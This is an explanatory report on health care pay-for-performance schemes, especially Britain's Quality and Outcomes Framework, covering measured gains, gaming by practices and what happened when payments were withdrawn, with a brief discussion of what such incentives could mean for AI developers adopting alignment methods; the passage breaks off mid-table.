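# Paying for evidence-based practice: what health care incentive schemes achieved and what incentives could do for AI alignment methods

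## Payment incentives in medicine and the question for AI alignment

Under pay for performance, part of a doctor's or hospital's income rises or falls with their score on chosen measures of care. Governments and insurers turned to it because, even when trials prove that a treatment works and guidelines recommend it, many patients still go without it. Health systems have now spent more than two decades rewarding providers for using such treatments or fining them for neglecting them. Some lawmakers and researchers want similar incentives for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, so that they adopt methods for keeping those systems safe. The medical schemes provide evidence of what such incentives do.

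Many people with heart disease do not take the standard medicines for preventing further attacks. In *Secondary Prevention Medications in 17 Countries Grouped by Income Level (PURE)*, Joseph, Avezum and colleagues (2025) followed people with diagnosed cardiovascular disease for a median of 12 years. The share taking at least one of these medicines was 41.3% at the first visit, peaked at 43.1% and fell to 31.3% by the last. In high-income countries it fell from 88.8% to 77.3%. Price does not obviously explain this. In the American College of Cardiology's *Cardiovascular Disease Medications Underused Globally* (2025), Harlan Krumholz, who edits the journal that published the study, called the treatments "readily available and inexpensive". The trend is less certain than the level. Participants may have under-reported their medicines, and the number with a diagnosis grew from 7,409 to 11,677,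 so the mix of patients changed between the first and last visits. A 2018 trial report, *A randomized matched-pairs study of feasibility, acceptability, and effectiveness of systems consultation*, cites research that put the rate of recommended care in the United States at about 55% across 30 conditions, roughly the same as in 2003.

### Ways of paying

Under fee-for-service, the payer gives the doctor a set fee for each visit, test or procedure. Income grows with volume, so the doctor has a reason to do too much. Under capitation, the payer gives a fixed sum for each registered patient, however much care that patient needs, so the doctor has a reason to do too little. Neither payment depends on whether the care was right, so payers add other incentives.

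The simplest addition is a bonus for reaching a quality target. Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework, which began in April 2004, pays general practices for points earned on clinical indicators. A penalty takes money away instead. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, cuts a year's payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals that score worst on infections and other harms that patients acquire in hospital (CMS, 2026). Because the penalty depends on rank, a hospital can improve and still be penalised. Some schemes mix bonus and penalty. According to the American Hospital Association's *IPPS Hospital Value-Based Purchasing*, Medicare holds back 2% of payments from more than 3,000 hospitals and redistributes all of it by quality score, so good performers get back more than they lost.

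Under shared savings, the payer sets a target for total spending on a group of patients, and if their doctors and hospitals spend less while meeting quality standards, they keep part of the difference. Under shared risk, they must also repay part of any overspend. CMS's *2026 Medicare Accountable Care Organization Initiatives Participation Highlights* (2026) puts the 2024 earnings of provider groups in Medicare's main scheme at $4.1 billion, with a further $2.5 billion saved for Medicare. LaPointe (2026), in *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*, reported savings of $2.5 billion again for 2025, the highest yet. Medicare measures these savings against targets it sets itself, which may not match what the patients would have cost without the scheme.

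Americans call all of this value-based payment, and it has spread widely without displacing the older fee-for-service system. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, covered 87.5% of insured Americans in the survey for its *2025 APM Methodology Report* (2026). It found that 44.9% of payments in 2024 went through shared savings or more advanced arrangements, compared with 45.2% the year before. TechTarget reports that 39.7% were still purely fee-for-service and another 15.4% were fee-for-service with some link to quality. The 44.9% overstates how much money depended on results, because insurers classified each whole payment by its dominant or most advanced feature.

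### What payers measure

A process indicator records whether someone did something, such as checking a patient's blood pressure. An intermediate outcome is a bodily result that predicts health, such as blood pressure below a target. An outcome is a result that ultimately matters to the patient, such as whether they have a stroke. Many researchers follow the physician Avedis Donabedian's scheme, which also includes structure, meaning the staff and equipment in place. The 2024 review *Impact of reimbursement systems on patient care* uses that scheme to sort 34 earlier reviews, which together cover 971 studies.

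Payers tend to prefer process indicators because doctors control whether the check happens, and it appears in the records at once. Strokes take years to show up and depend on much that doctors cannot change, and paying for low stroke rates gives doctors a motive to avoid the sickest patients. But a process indicator can improve without benefiting anyone. Recorded quality, meaning care as it appears in the records used for payment, can also drift from the care that patients get. Raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure is called gaming.

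*General practice incentives* (Harris, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 reviews of payment in primary care. It found sufficient evidence that adding performance pay to capitation or fee-for-service brings small improvements in quality, more pronounced for process measures and intermediate outcomes. It found insufficient evidence for outcomes such as death, largely because few studies had measured them. One of the reviews found that performance pay improved process measures for smoking cessation but not quit rates. *From Volume to Value*, a systematic review from August 2026, reached similar conclusions and rated the certainty of the evidence between very low and moderate.

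### A doctor with two tasks

Economists treat payment as a problem between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. In the older models the agent had one task, and stronger pay for results bought more effort but also exposed the agent to more risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores teaches basic skills at the expense of creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Pay in such a job affects how the agent divides attention among duties as well as how hard the agent works.

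Suppose the payer can measure task 1 and cannot measure task 2 at all, and the agent does some of both. The best rate of pay for task 1 is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the payer of a little more work on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how steeply the agent's cost of effort rises on each task, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. The important term is C₁₂, which is positive when work on one task makes work on the other harder, as when the same tired person does both. Then the best rate falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, and it can drop below zero even though the payer wants more of task 1. When C₁₂ is negative, the tasks help each other and the best rate rises instead. For example, a patient who comes in for a paid blood pressure check may also mention chest pain.

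Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract is a fixed wage with no incentive pay when effort is fully interchangeable between tasks and the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work. On a fixed wage, the agent willingly puts in effort up to some limit and does not mind how it is divided between tasks. With any bonus on the measured task, however small, the agent shifts all of their effort to that task.

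A simpler example has a less extreme answer. A doctor has 10 hours to split between a measured task (t₁ hours) and an unmeasured one (t₂ hours), and chooses the split that maximises

ln(t₁) + ln(t₂) + b·t₁

The logarithms represent the doctor's own satisfaction in doing each task well, which grows less with each extra hour, and b is the bonus per hour on the measured task. At the best split, an extra hour is worth the same on either task, so 1/t₁ + b = 1/t₂. With b = 0, the doctor spends 5 hours on each task. With b = 0.3, substituting t₂ = 10 − t₁ gives 0.3·t₁² − t₁ − 10 = 0, so t₁ is about 7.7 hours and t₂ about 2.3.

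The bonus succeeds by the payer's measure, raising measured activity by more than half. Whether patients gain depends on how much the other task is worth to them. If their benefit is ln(t₁) + ln(t₂), it falls from 3.22 to 2.88. The bonus can help patients if the unmeasured task matters less to them than the doctor thinks. In this example, they gain if it carries less than about 56% of the weight of the measured task. A critic and a defender of the same bonus may therefore agree about how doctors respond and disagree only about the value of the unmeasured task.

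The example assumes a fixed total of 10 hours, so pay can shift effort between tasks but cannot add any. It also assumes that the two tasks compete and never help each other, that the payer observes t₁ perfectly, and that the doctor cannot fake it. Finally, it assumes that the doctor cares about both tasks without pay and that the bonus does not change how much. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows noisy measurement and lets total effort grow, but it also assumes that the agent will do some work unpaid and that pay does not alter that willingness.

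### When a bonus has little to work on

Crowding out is the loss of unpaid effort or professional motivation that comes from paying for particular tasks. The example already shows the doctor moving hours away from the unmeasured task. Payment can also change the doctor's motivation, so that the work starts to seem like something done for money. If the bonus of 0.3 also halved how much the doctor cared about both tasks, the split would move further, to about 8.6 and 1.4. The two effects are hard to separate while the payments last. Harris and colleagues found that gains were mostly confined to activities that earned money and that unpaid areas sometimes suffered, but a shift of attention could produce that pattern without any change in motives. The period after a scheme ends is more informative, because a shift of attention should reverse when the money stops and damaged motivation might not.

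A ceiling effect arises when performance is already close to its maximum, so an incentive has little room to improve it. A payment cap can also create one. Harris and colleagues describe improvements that levelled off once practices reached the top threshold for payment. In the heart medicine figures, almost nine in ten patients in the high-income countries were taking a preventive medicine at the start, which left a bonus little to add. In the lower-middle-income countries fewer than three in ten were, but doctors' lack of interest is unlikely to explain most of the gap, so a bonus might not help much there either.

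A bonus to a doctor works only if the doctor could already do what it rewards but wasn't sufficiently inclined to. It does nothing about a pharmacy without stock or a patient who stops taking the tablets, and money that arrives after the results are in cannot pay for the nurse needed to produce them. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that many US practices and hospitals lack the data systems and staff to meet their payment targets, and that this is a significant reason for the mixed results of value-based payment. This is a commentary, not a study, but insurers in AHIP's survey reported similar problems. Their top three barriers to the new payment models included providers' ability to put the models into operation, their readiness, and their willingness to take on financial risk.

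### A laboratory test

*Physicians' incentives, patients' characteristics, and quality of care* (Brosig-Koch, Groß and colleagues, 2025) came close to isolating the case in which motivation is the only obstacle to good care. Between 2011 and 2013, 107 people in Germany (20 physicians, 44 medical students and 43 other students) played the role of a doctor at a computer. Each chose how many services, from 0 to 10, to give each of nine invented patients. The best number was 3, 5 or 7, depending on how ill the patient was, and participants could see it, along with their own profit from each choice. The benefits to the invented patients were converted into real money for cataract operations, so selfish choices left less money for real patients.

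Participants were randomly assigned to earn either a fee per service or a flat sum per patient. They treated all nine patients on that basis, then treated them again with a bonus for coming within one service of the best number. The bonus raised the highest possible profit by 20%.

| | Average services, no bonus | With bonus | Average distance from best care, no bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
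| Fee-for-service | 6.69 | 5.59 | 1.82 | 0.63 |
| Capitation | 3.32 | 4.40 | 1.77 | 0.65 |

The average best number was 5, so fee-for-service produced too much care and capitation too little, as theory predicts. The bonus removed close to two thirds of the error under both, and patients' benefit rose from about 71% of the possible maximum to about 90%. Mildly ill patients gained most under fee-for-service, where they had been overtreated the most, and severely ill patients gained most under capitation. Each extra unit of patient benefit required 1.03 units of added pay under fee-for-service and 2.58 under capitation.

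With the bonus in place, the most profitable choice was always exactly one service away from the best care, but the average choice was only about 0.65 services away. Participants on average still gave up some profit for the patient, so the bonus had not fully crowded out their concern.

The result is good evidence that doctors' choices respond to money, but weaker evidence of how doctors would respond in clinics. The payer in the experiment knew the right treatment for each patient and observed each choice perfectly. Participants had no unmeasured task to neglect, and nothing stopped them from giving the right care if they wanted to. Brosig-Koch and colleagues matched the bonus to the rise in pay under the British scheme. They call it relatively high and doubt that payers could always adjust bonuses so finely outside the laboratory. Everyone also played the round without a bonus first, so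 practice may account for some of the gain.

### Judging a real scheme

Care often improves for reasons unrelated to payment, but a simple before-and-after comparison attributes all the improvement to the scheme. An interrupted time series instead compares results after the change with the trend before it. If the share of patients getting a treatment was rising by 2 percentage points a year and rises by 5 in the first year of a bonus, the estimated effect is 3 points. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, pooled only studies with at least three measurements before the change and three after, since a trend estimated from fewer is very unreliable. The estimate can still include the effect of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a new guideline.

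Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that the scheme affected with the change in a group that it did not. Suppose hospitals in a bonus scheme go from 80% to 88% on some measure while hospitals outside it go from 78% to 84%. The estimated effect is 8 minus 6, or 2 percentage points. This method removes the effect of a new guideline that reached both groups equally, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the bonus, which is doubtful if the keenest hospitals volunteered. Estimated effects tend to be smaller when the methods are more rigorous. Harris and colleagues found gains mainly in the less rigorous studies, and the reviews at low risk of bias were less likely to report a benefit.

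### Alignment methods

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system pursue intended goals, or for checking that it does. Examples are training a model on people's judgements of its answers, testing it with hostile requests before release, and monitoring its behaviour in use. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, may not adopt a method because it takes staff time and computing power, delays a release, or lets rivals who skip it get ahead. A developer may also hold back because the evidence that the method works is thin. A subsidy can offset the expense and delay, and a rule that binds every company can remove the rivals' advantage, but neither shows whether the method works. The heart medicines that patients were not taking, by contrast, had already been tested in trials.

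## Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework: gains and gaming

Most British general practitioners (GPs) own small practices that contract with the National Health Service (NHS) to treat registered patients, who pay almost nothing. *The role of the Quality and Outcomes Framework in the care of long-term conditions* (Forbes, Marchand and colleagues, 2017) traces the scheme's origins to years of underinvestment in these practices, low morale among GPs and uneven quality of care. Under a new contract in 2004, practices would deliver better care and the government would raise their income, which Ho and colleagues say both sides thought necessary to recruit and keep doctors. The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) linked the extra income to better care, so it was partly a pay rise from the start.

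The first version had 146 indicators worth up to 1,050 points. Clinical care accounted for 550 of these points, and most of the rest rewarded things such as good organisation and patient surveys. *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) puts the maximum payment for an average practice of four GPs at about £130,000 in 2005/06. It also cites evidence that the scheme raised GPs' incomes by about a quarter, or £20,000 a year, while their working hours fell. At its height the scheme provided 20 to 25% of practices' income, a much larger share than performance pay does in most countries.

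The Scottish School of Primary Care points out that the 2004 contract introduced the bonus alongside investment in computers, publication of each practice's scores and the right to give up out-of-hours work. An improvement after 2004 could be due to any of these changes or to the bonus.

### From points to pounds

Most clinical indicators are percentages, such as the share of patients with heart disease whose blood pressure is below a target. Each has a maximum number of points, a lower threshold below which the practice earns nothing and an upper threshold above which it earns no more. In between, the points rise in a straight line:

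points = (achievement − lower threshold) / (upper threshold − lower threshold) × maximum points

NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) includes a new indicator worth up to 5 points for referring adults with obesity to a weight management programme within 90 days of recording their body mass index. Points rise from zero when a practice refers 10% of these patients to the full 5 when it refers 30%. A practice that refers 22 of 100 such patients earns (22 − 10) / (30 − 10) × 5 = 3 points. Londonwide LMCs' *Surviving the GP Contract 2026/27* (2026), a briefing for London GPs, lists a point at £227.95, so the practice earns about £684 before any adjustment for its size.

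Practices may also remove patients from the calculation, which NHS England now calls a personalised care adjustment and which was formerly called exception reporting. If the practice excludes 10 of the 78 patients it did not refer, its achievement rises to 22 out of 90, or 24.4%. That earns 3.6 points and about £823, a gain of £139 without any more referrals. To earn the same amount through referrals, it would have had to refer two or three more patients.

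Under NHS England's rules, a patient who receives the care counts as a success even if the practice has also recorded a reason for excluding them. Exclusions therefore remove only failures, so they can raise a practice's score but not lower it.

The upper threshold created a different gap between pay and care. In 2004 a practice earned all 19 points for blood pressure control in heart disease once it reached 70%. A practice that had 100 such patients and excluded 5 could earn all the points with 67 under control, and then had no financial reason to treat the other 33.

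### Recorded care after 2004

Ho and colleagues estimated how far each indicator moved above or below its earlier trend after payment began. At one year, the median across 83 indicators was 6.1 percentage points above trend, and 74 of the 83 had improved. At three years, the median was only 0.7 points above trend, and 40 of the 72 indicators they could still assess were above trend. The table gives medians in percentage points, with the number of indicators in brackets. Simple processes are those a doctor can do in any consultation, such as measuring blood pressure. Complex processes, such as screening the eyes of patients with diabetes, usually need a separate appointment.

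| Type of indicator | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| All paid indicators | +6.1 (83) | +0.7 (72) |
| Simple processes | +5.8 (38) | +0.6 (28) |
| Complex processes | +24.3 (16) | +10.1 (15) |
| Intermediate outcomes | +2.6 (14) | −0.7 (14) |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 (15) | +3.2 (15) |
| Never paid | 0.0 (19) | −1.9 (19) |

Complex processes improved most, perhaps because practices had been doing them least often. Across all paid indicators, gains were smaller where performance was higher before payment began (correlation of −0.77 at one year), which suggests a ceiling effect. Gains for treatments were small but lasted, and the largest of these were all for influenza vaccination.

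The three-year figures depend on the strong assumption that, without the payments, care would have kept improving at its pre-2004 rate. Care was already improving then because doctors had new national guidelines and were setting up registers and recall systems for patients with long-term conditions. If an indicator stood at 70%, 75% and 80% in the three years before payment, the trend would predict 85%, 90% and 95% for the next three. If practices actually achieved 91%, 93% and 95%, the estimated effect would be 6 points in the first year, 3 in the second and zero in the third.

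One explanation is that the bonus only brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. But the last patients are usually the hardest to reach, so the indicator might have levelled off at 88% without the bonus, which would mean the bonus was still adding 7 points in the third year. We can't tell from the figures which is right. Ho and colleagues left out 11 indicators for which the trend predicted more than 100% by the third year. They think ceiling effects may have led them to underestimate the benefit, although indicators with plenty of room to improve showed a similar pattern. They also estimate that the gains reversed when payment was withdrawn, and these estimates are easier to interpret because performance was steady beforehand.

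Some of the recorded improvement may also come from better record-keeping. The QOF treats an unrecorded blood pressure as uncontrolled. If a practice starts recording readings it used to take but not write down, its score for blood pressure control can rise without any change in its patients' blood pressure. The true gain in intermediate outcomes at one year may therefore be even smaller than the small gain recorded.

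Care that the scheme never paid for declined, as the multi-task model would predict if doctors moved their attention to paid work. Simple processes fell furthest, to 4.3 points below trend. But all 19 of these indicators come from a single study, and the estimate relies on the same kind of projected trend, so part of the decline may be care that was levelling off anyway.

Other evidence suggests that some tasks help each other. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which paying for an activity, such as advice on giving up smoking, in one group of patients was followed by more of it in groups the payment did not cover. *Multitasking, two-part contracts, and bunching* (2025), an economic study of how British GPs manage chronic disease, found that some tasks complemented each other and none displaced another. Both findings could be right if paid tasks compete mainly with work outside the scheme,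 such as dealing with the patient's other concerns.

Gillam, Siriwardena and Steel (2012), in *Pay-for-Performance in the United Kingdom*, reviewed 94 studies and found that patients saw their usual doctor less often and were less satisfied with continuity of care. Patients' views of communication, nursing and care overall did not change significantly. Doctors and nurses reported better teamwork and a larger role for nurses, but said that working through a checklist could distract them from what patients wanted to talk about.

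### Deaths, admissions and cost

Trials had shown that many of the treatments the QOF paid for prevent deaths, so delivering more of them should have saved lives. *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality* (Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues, 2016) compared Britain with high-income countries that had no such scheme, using deaths before the age of 75 from the diseases the QOF targeted, including heart disease, stroke and diabetes, from 1994 to 2010.

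A simple difference-in-differences comparison with 27 countries suggested that the scheme prevented 12.8 deaths per 100,000 people. But British death rates were already falling faster than those elsewhere before 2004, so this estimate includes the effect of an older trend. Ryan and colleagues constructed a "synthetic UK", a weighted average of 11 countries chosen to match Britain's death rates before the scheme as closely as possible. Ireland, the United States and Australia had the largest weights. With this comparison, the estimated reduction was only 3.7 deaths per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.2 fewer deaths to 0.8 more.

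This doesn't prove the effect was zero. A different statistical test in the same paper gives a much wider interval, from 23 fewer deaths to 16 more, so the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Ryan and colleagues doubt that the study was too short to detect one, because treatments for heart disease reduce deaths within a few years and they had seven years of data.

The earlier hope of saving lives came from a modelling estimate, cited by Gillam and colleagues, that the QOF could save 11 lives per 100,000 people in its first year but no additional lives in the second, because a typical practice was already above the payment thresholds. The estimate assumed that recorded improvements were real and that the payments had caused them. If the true gain over trend was close to the median of 0.7 points at three years, it would probably be too small to see in national death rates.

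The evidence on hospital admissions is more favourable. Forbes and colleagues describe a study of emergency admissions that good community care can prevent, covering all English practices from 1998 to 2010. Before the scheme, admission rates for conditions later included in the QOF were similar to those for other preventable conditions, but by 2010 they were 8% lower. Emergency admissions overall rose by 34%, so the scheme was associated with a slower rise, not a fall. Most of the difference came from coronary heart disease, which national standards and other programmes also targeted in those years, and the study could not separate their effects from the QOF's.

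The government paid practices about £5.86 billion in the scheme's first seven years, and billions more went on administration and computers. Gillam and colleagues found few attempts to assess whether this was good value for money. One analysis, which covered a minority of the indicators, concluded that the payments were cost-effective even if care improved only modestly. The improvement needed to justify the payment ranged from less than 1% to 20%, depending on the indicator. If the gain over trend was under one point by the third year, many of the payments would not have met this threshold. The analysis left out the cost of running the scheme. It also found no relationship between how much the scheme paid for an area of care and how much health that care was likely to produce.

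### Excluding patients

The QOF needed some way to leave patients out. A doctor should not push a dying patient to meet a cholesterol target, and without exclusions a practice would lose money by accepting patients who refuse treatment. NHS England now allows a practice to exclude a patient if

- the treatment is unsuitable, for example because of an allergy
- the patient has declined it after a discussion
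- the patient has not replied to at least two invitations sent a week or more apart
- the patient has only recently joined the practice or received the diagnosis
- a necessary service is unavailable, which applies to three indicators, including obesity referral.

Doctors must judge each case separately and record the reason. Local NHS commissioners may inspect a sample of records, but practices do not routinely send in evidence.

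Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* reports an early study of English practices by Tim Doran and colleagues. The median practice excluded 5.3% of patients, and exclusions added an estimated 1.5% to the cost of the scheme. Practices excluded patients most often from targets for treatments and intermediate outcomes, and least often from targets for routine checks. Honest exclusions would probably follow this pattern, because far more patients have a good medical reason to avoid a drug than a blood pressure check. Doran and colleagues concluded that exclusions had substantial benefits, partly because they reduce the temptation to turn away "difficult" patients. A later study of 8,229 practices, *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, found a median exclusion rate of 2.7% in 2008/09, with patients who had actively refused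 care accounting for only 0.44%.

Low exclusion rates do not rule out gaming. A practice gains by excluding another patient only if it is below the upper threshold, and the value of a point rose by 75% between the first and second years. Gravelle and colleagues therefore compared 916 Scottish practices to see whether those below the threshold in the first year excluded more patients in the second.

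Practices did exclude more patients on the indicators where they had fallen short. The exclusion rate on those indicators was 8.55%, against an estimated 7.25% if there had been no incentive to exclude, which would make about 15% of these exclusions questionable. The paper's summary gives a lower figure of 10.9%, equal to 0.87% of patients. Practices that missed the threshold may have had patients who were harder to treat and needed more exclusions for good reasons. Gravelle and colleagues adjusted for local poverty, illness and ethnicity, but such adjustments are never complete. On either figure, the test gives no reason to doubt at least 85% of the exclusions.

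Practices could also alter the list of patients with each disease. A practice below the upper threshold could raise its percentage by listing fewer patients, while one above it earned more by listing extra patients, because the value of a point rose with the number on the list. Practices above the threshold in the first year reported disease rates 3.5% higher in the second than they otherwise would have. This is harder to call gaming, since a practice that finds undiagnosed diabetes has helped its patients. The later journal version is Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010), "Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract: Treating, Cheating and Case Finding?"

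The same Scottish data contain evidence that doctors did more than they were paid for. About nine in ten practices were above the upper thresholds, and they could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing any income.

Kontopantelis and colleagues found that 48% of patients excluded from the diabetes indicators met the quality standard anyway, although this varied from 8% to 80% between indicators. They also found that practices were more likely to exclude older and poorer patients and those with several illnesses. Excluded patients were about 37% more likely to die in the following year if the reason was medical, and 20% more likely if they had refused the care. These figures do not show that exclusion caused harm, because doctors properly exclude people who are too ill for a target, and such people are more likely to die. But they do mean that the scheme gave practices the least financial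 reason to improve care for some of their sickest patients.

### Readings at the target

Blood pressure varies from minute to minute, and the doctor who earns the bonus also takes the reading. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of the year, and clustered at the payment target.

The clearest example comes from a period when the scheme temporarily set a stricter target for younger patients with high blood pressure. Economists studied how doctors responded by comparing the records of 107,148 patients. Prescribing of blood pressure drugs rose by 1.2 percentage points, as the government wanted. Doctors also became 8.8 points more likely to measure again when the first reading missed the new target. Repeating a doubtful reading is good practice, but repeating only those that miss the target lowers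 the recorded figures, because unusually high readings are retaken and unusually low ones are kept. Exclusions rose by 0.8 points. The share of patients recorded at exactly the target rose by 3.1 points to 16.6%, which is hard to explain unless doctors rounded down or stopped measuring once a reading met the target.

Doctors responded to the scheme by treating more patients and also by adjusting the record, and an evaluator who saw only the payment data would have counted both as better control. Forbes and colleagues warn that raising thresholds may be counterproductive, since it can lead to doctors excluding more patients, which raises apparent achievement with no real increase in care.

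### Rich and poor areas

Practices in poor areas started behind but nearly caught up on the scheme's own measures. Gillam and colleagues report that the gap in median achievement between practices in the richest and poorest fifths of areas shrank from 4% to 0.8% between 2004 and 2007. Part of the gap may have closed because practices already near the maximum score had little room to improve.

The gap did not close completely. *General practice characteristics associated with pay-for-performance in the UK* (Srai, Cromwell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found that practices in deprived areas usually had lower overall scores, as did practices with more patients over 65. Most of these studies covered only the scheme's first two years. If the pattern persists, the scheme pays less to practices whose patients have the greatest need.

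This problem is most severe for childhood vaccination. Three indicators are worth 18 points each, with lower thresholds of 89%, 86% and 81%. A practice that raised its measles vaccination rate from 50% to 60% earned nothing for a great deal of work. NHS England found a strong correlation between deprivation and lower achievement on these indicators, with practices in deprived areas less likely to reach even the lower threshold.

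The exclusion rules make this worse. To prevent gaming, NHS England allows a practice to leave out a child only if the vaccine is medically unsuitable or the child registered too late to get it in time. Children whose parents refuse still count against the practice. This stops practices from improving their scores by excluding those children, but it also means they can lose income because local parents mistrust vaccines.

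From April 2026 practices can earn vaccination points in a second way, by improving on their own average for the previous two years. Payment starts at an improvement of 5 percentage points and reaches the maximum at 18, 23 or 30 points, depending on the indicator. NHS England calculates both scores and pays the higher one. NHS England's examples for the first dose of the measles vaccine, with the payment worked out at £227.95 a point, are:

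| Practice | Earlier average | Rate in 2026/27 | Points by threshold | Points by improvement | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 0 | 5 | £1,140 |
| B | 82% | 89% | 5.4 | 2 | £1,231 |
| C | 90% | 96% | 18 | 1 | £4,103 |

Practice C still earns more than three times as much as practice A for a smaller improvement. NHS England designed it this way because it wants practices to aim for the coverage that stops measles from spreading. Paying for improvement also carries a risk, because a practice that does well now will find the next payment harder to earn if NHS England later recalculates the averages from more recent years.

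### The scheme in 2025 and 2026

In 2022/23, NHS England spent £769 million on the QOF, whose share of practice income had fallen to about 8%. According to Ho and colleagues, both sides had become unhappy with the 2004 deal because the government felt it was paying for steady quality instead of improvement, while GPs saw their incomes fall after inflation and recruitment problems return.

England retired 32 indicators in 2025. The 2026/27 framework has 582 points, a little over half the original total. NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27* adds 18 points, worth about £25 million, for two obesity indicators. One is the referral indicator described above. The other, worth 13 points, rewards practices for discussing treatment with eligible patients and offering them weight-loss medicine along with support to change their habits.

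NHS England also moved 95 existing points. A new diabetes indicator pays only for patients who have had all eight recommended checks in the year, so a patient who has had seven counts as a failure. This makes it harder to earn money from the easiest checks alone, and the thresholds are low, at 35% and 75%, to reflect the stricter standard. A heart failure indicator now requires all four recommended types of medicine. The blood pressure indicators automatically leave out patients with moderate or severe frailty, so doctors no longer have to exclude them one by one. This should reduce paperwork and opportunities for gaming, although it also gives practices a financial reason to diagnose frailty.

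NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26* (2026) reports that 75.8% of practices earned more than 90% of the available points, so most practices still have little more to gain. Exclusion rates ranged from 1.8% for smoking to 28.5% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The 28.5% is far above the rates in the early studies, but those rates were averages across many diseases.

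The 2004 terms were negotiated, but according to the BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026), NHS England imposed the new terms after the doctors' negotiating committee had rejected the contract. The committee has "significant concern" about the funding and workload of the obesity indicators.

Harris and colleagues' international review of general practice incentives, written to guide reform in Australia, gives limited support to this kind of redesign. Besides the small gains in processes, they found some evidence that performance pay works better when combined with other incentives, such as reputation, and with help improving care. They found no evidence that it reduces health inequalities. Because 16 of the 20 reviews they examined included British schemes, their conclusions do not independently confirm the British results. They recommend testing the cost-effectiveness of each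 indicator, particularly before a scheme starts in full. England introduced its obesity indicators and vaccination improvement payments nationwide in April 2026. Since 98.3% of practices were in the scheme the year before, almost no English practices are left for comparison.

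## What happened when British doctors stopped being paid for targets

The effect of starting the QOF payments is hard to measure because care was already improving in 2004. The effect of ending a payment is easier to measure because, as Ho and colleagues point out, recorded quality was steady beforehand. If 80% of patients got a check in each of the last three years of payment and 68% got it the year after, the end of the payment is the most likely cause of the 12-point drop. But the data look the same whether doctors stopped doing the check or only stopped recording it.

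### Indicators dropped in 2006 and 2011

The QOF dropped 11 indicators in 2006 and 2011, most of them because achievement had nearly reached its maximum. The national payment database does not track an indicator after it leaves the scheme, so *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) calculated eight of the dropped indicators from the patient records of 644 practices.

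Care changed little after the payments stopped. The share of patients with asthma who had a flu vaccination stayed between 78% and 79%. The share of patients on lithium, a psychiatric drug, whose blood levels were checked rose from 91.1% in the last year of payment to 92.5% six years later. Of the six tests dropped in 2011, only cholesterol testing in heart disease fell significantly below its expected level, by 1.2 percentage points, or two to three patients in an average practice. Kontopantelis and colleagues suggested that payers could retire indicators once performance was high and spend the money on something new. Two weeks later, Guthrie and Morales saw "no evidence of serious harm so far" in their BMJ editorial, *What happens when pay for performance stops?* (2014).

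All six indicators dropped in 2011 had paid practices for taking a measurement, such as a blood pressure reading, but the QOF still paid them for getting the result under control. It counts an unmeasured patient as uncontrolled, so a practice that stopped measuring would still have lost money.

Flu vaccination in asthma is a better test. Practices were still paid to vaccinate about a third of these patients, because of their age or another illness, but not the rest. The overall rate held steady even though new evidence had cast doubt on the vaccine's benefit in asthma, and it could hardly have done so if practices had stopped vaccinating the patients they were no longer paid for.

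### Twelve indicators dropped in England in 2014

A larger cut in 2014 removed payments that often had no such backup. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) tracked 12 of the dropped indicators and 6 that stayed in the scheme, using records from 2010 to 2017 in 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients.

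All 12 measures that lost their payments fell in the first year, while the 6 that still earned money barely changed. Recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell most, by 62.3 percentage points. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points and cholesterol control in heart disease by 10.7. According to Pulse's *GP quality of care declined after QOF incentives were removed, study claims*, all 12 were still well down after three years, and the fall for lifestyle advice had reached 71.6 points.

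The QOF stopped paying for blood sugar tests for patients with serious mental illness but still paid practices to record their blood pressure and alcohol use. After three years, blood sugar testing had fallen by 37.5 points, while the indicators that still earned money had changed little. These patients were evidently still seeing their doctors, so a general decline in their care cannot explain the fall.

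Even so, the people who ran the scheme chose which indicators to drop, either because performance was high and stable or because they thought the activity mattered less. Doctors may have agreed that some of these activities mattered less and been glad to stop them.

### Scotland ends the scheme

Scotland abolished the whole QOF in April 2016 to reduce paperwork and give GPs more time for patients, but it kept collecting the figures for three more years. In *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) compared 16 indicators in 979 Scottish practices with the same indicators in 7,921 English practices, where payment continued. Because every payment in Scotland ended at once, nobody had picked these indicators as safe to drop, and no linked payments remained to support performance on them.

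One year later, 12 of the 16 had fallen significantly relative to England, and 10 were still significantly lower after three years. The table shows some of the differences from England, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Indicator | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan recorded, serious mental illness | −31.0 | −40.2 |
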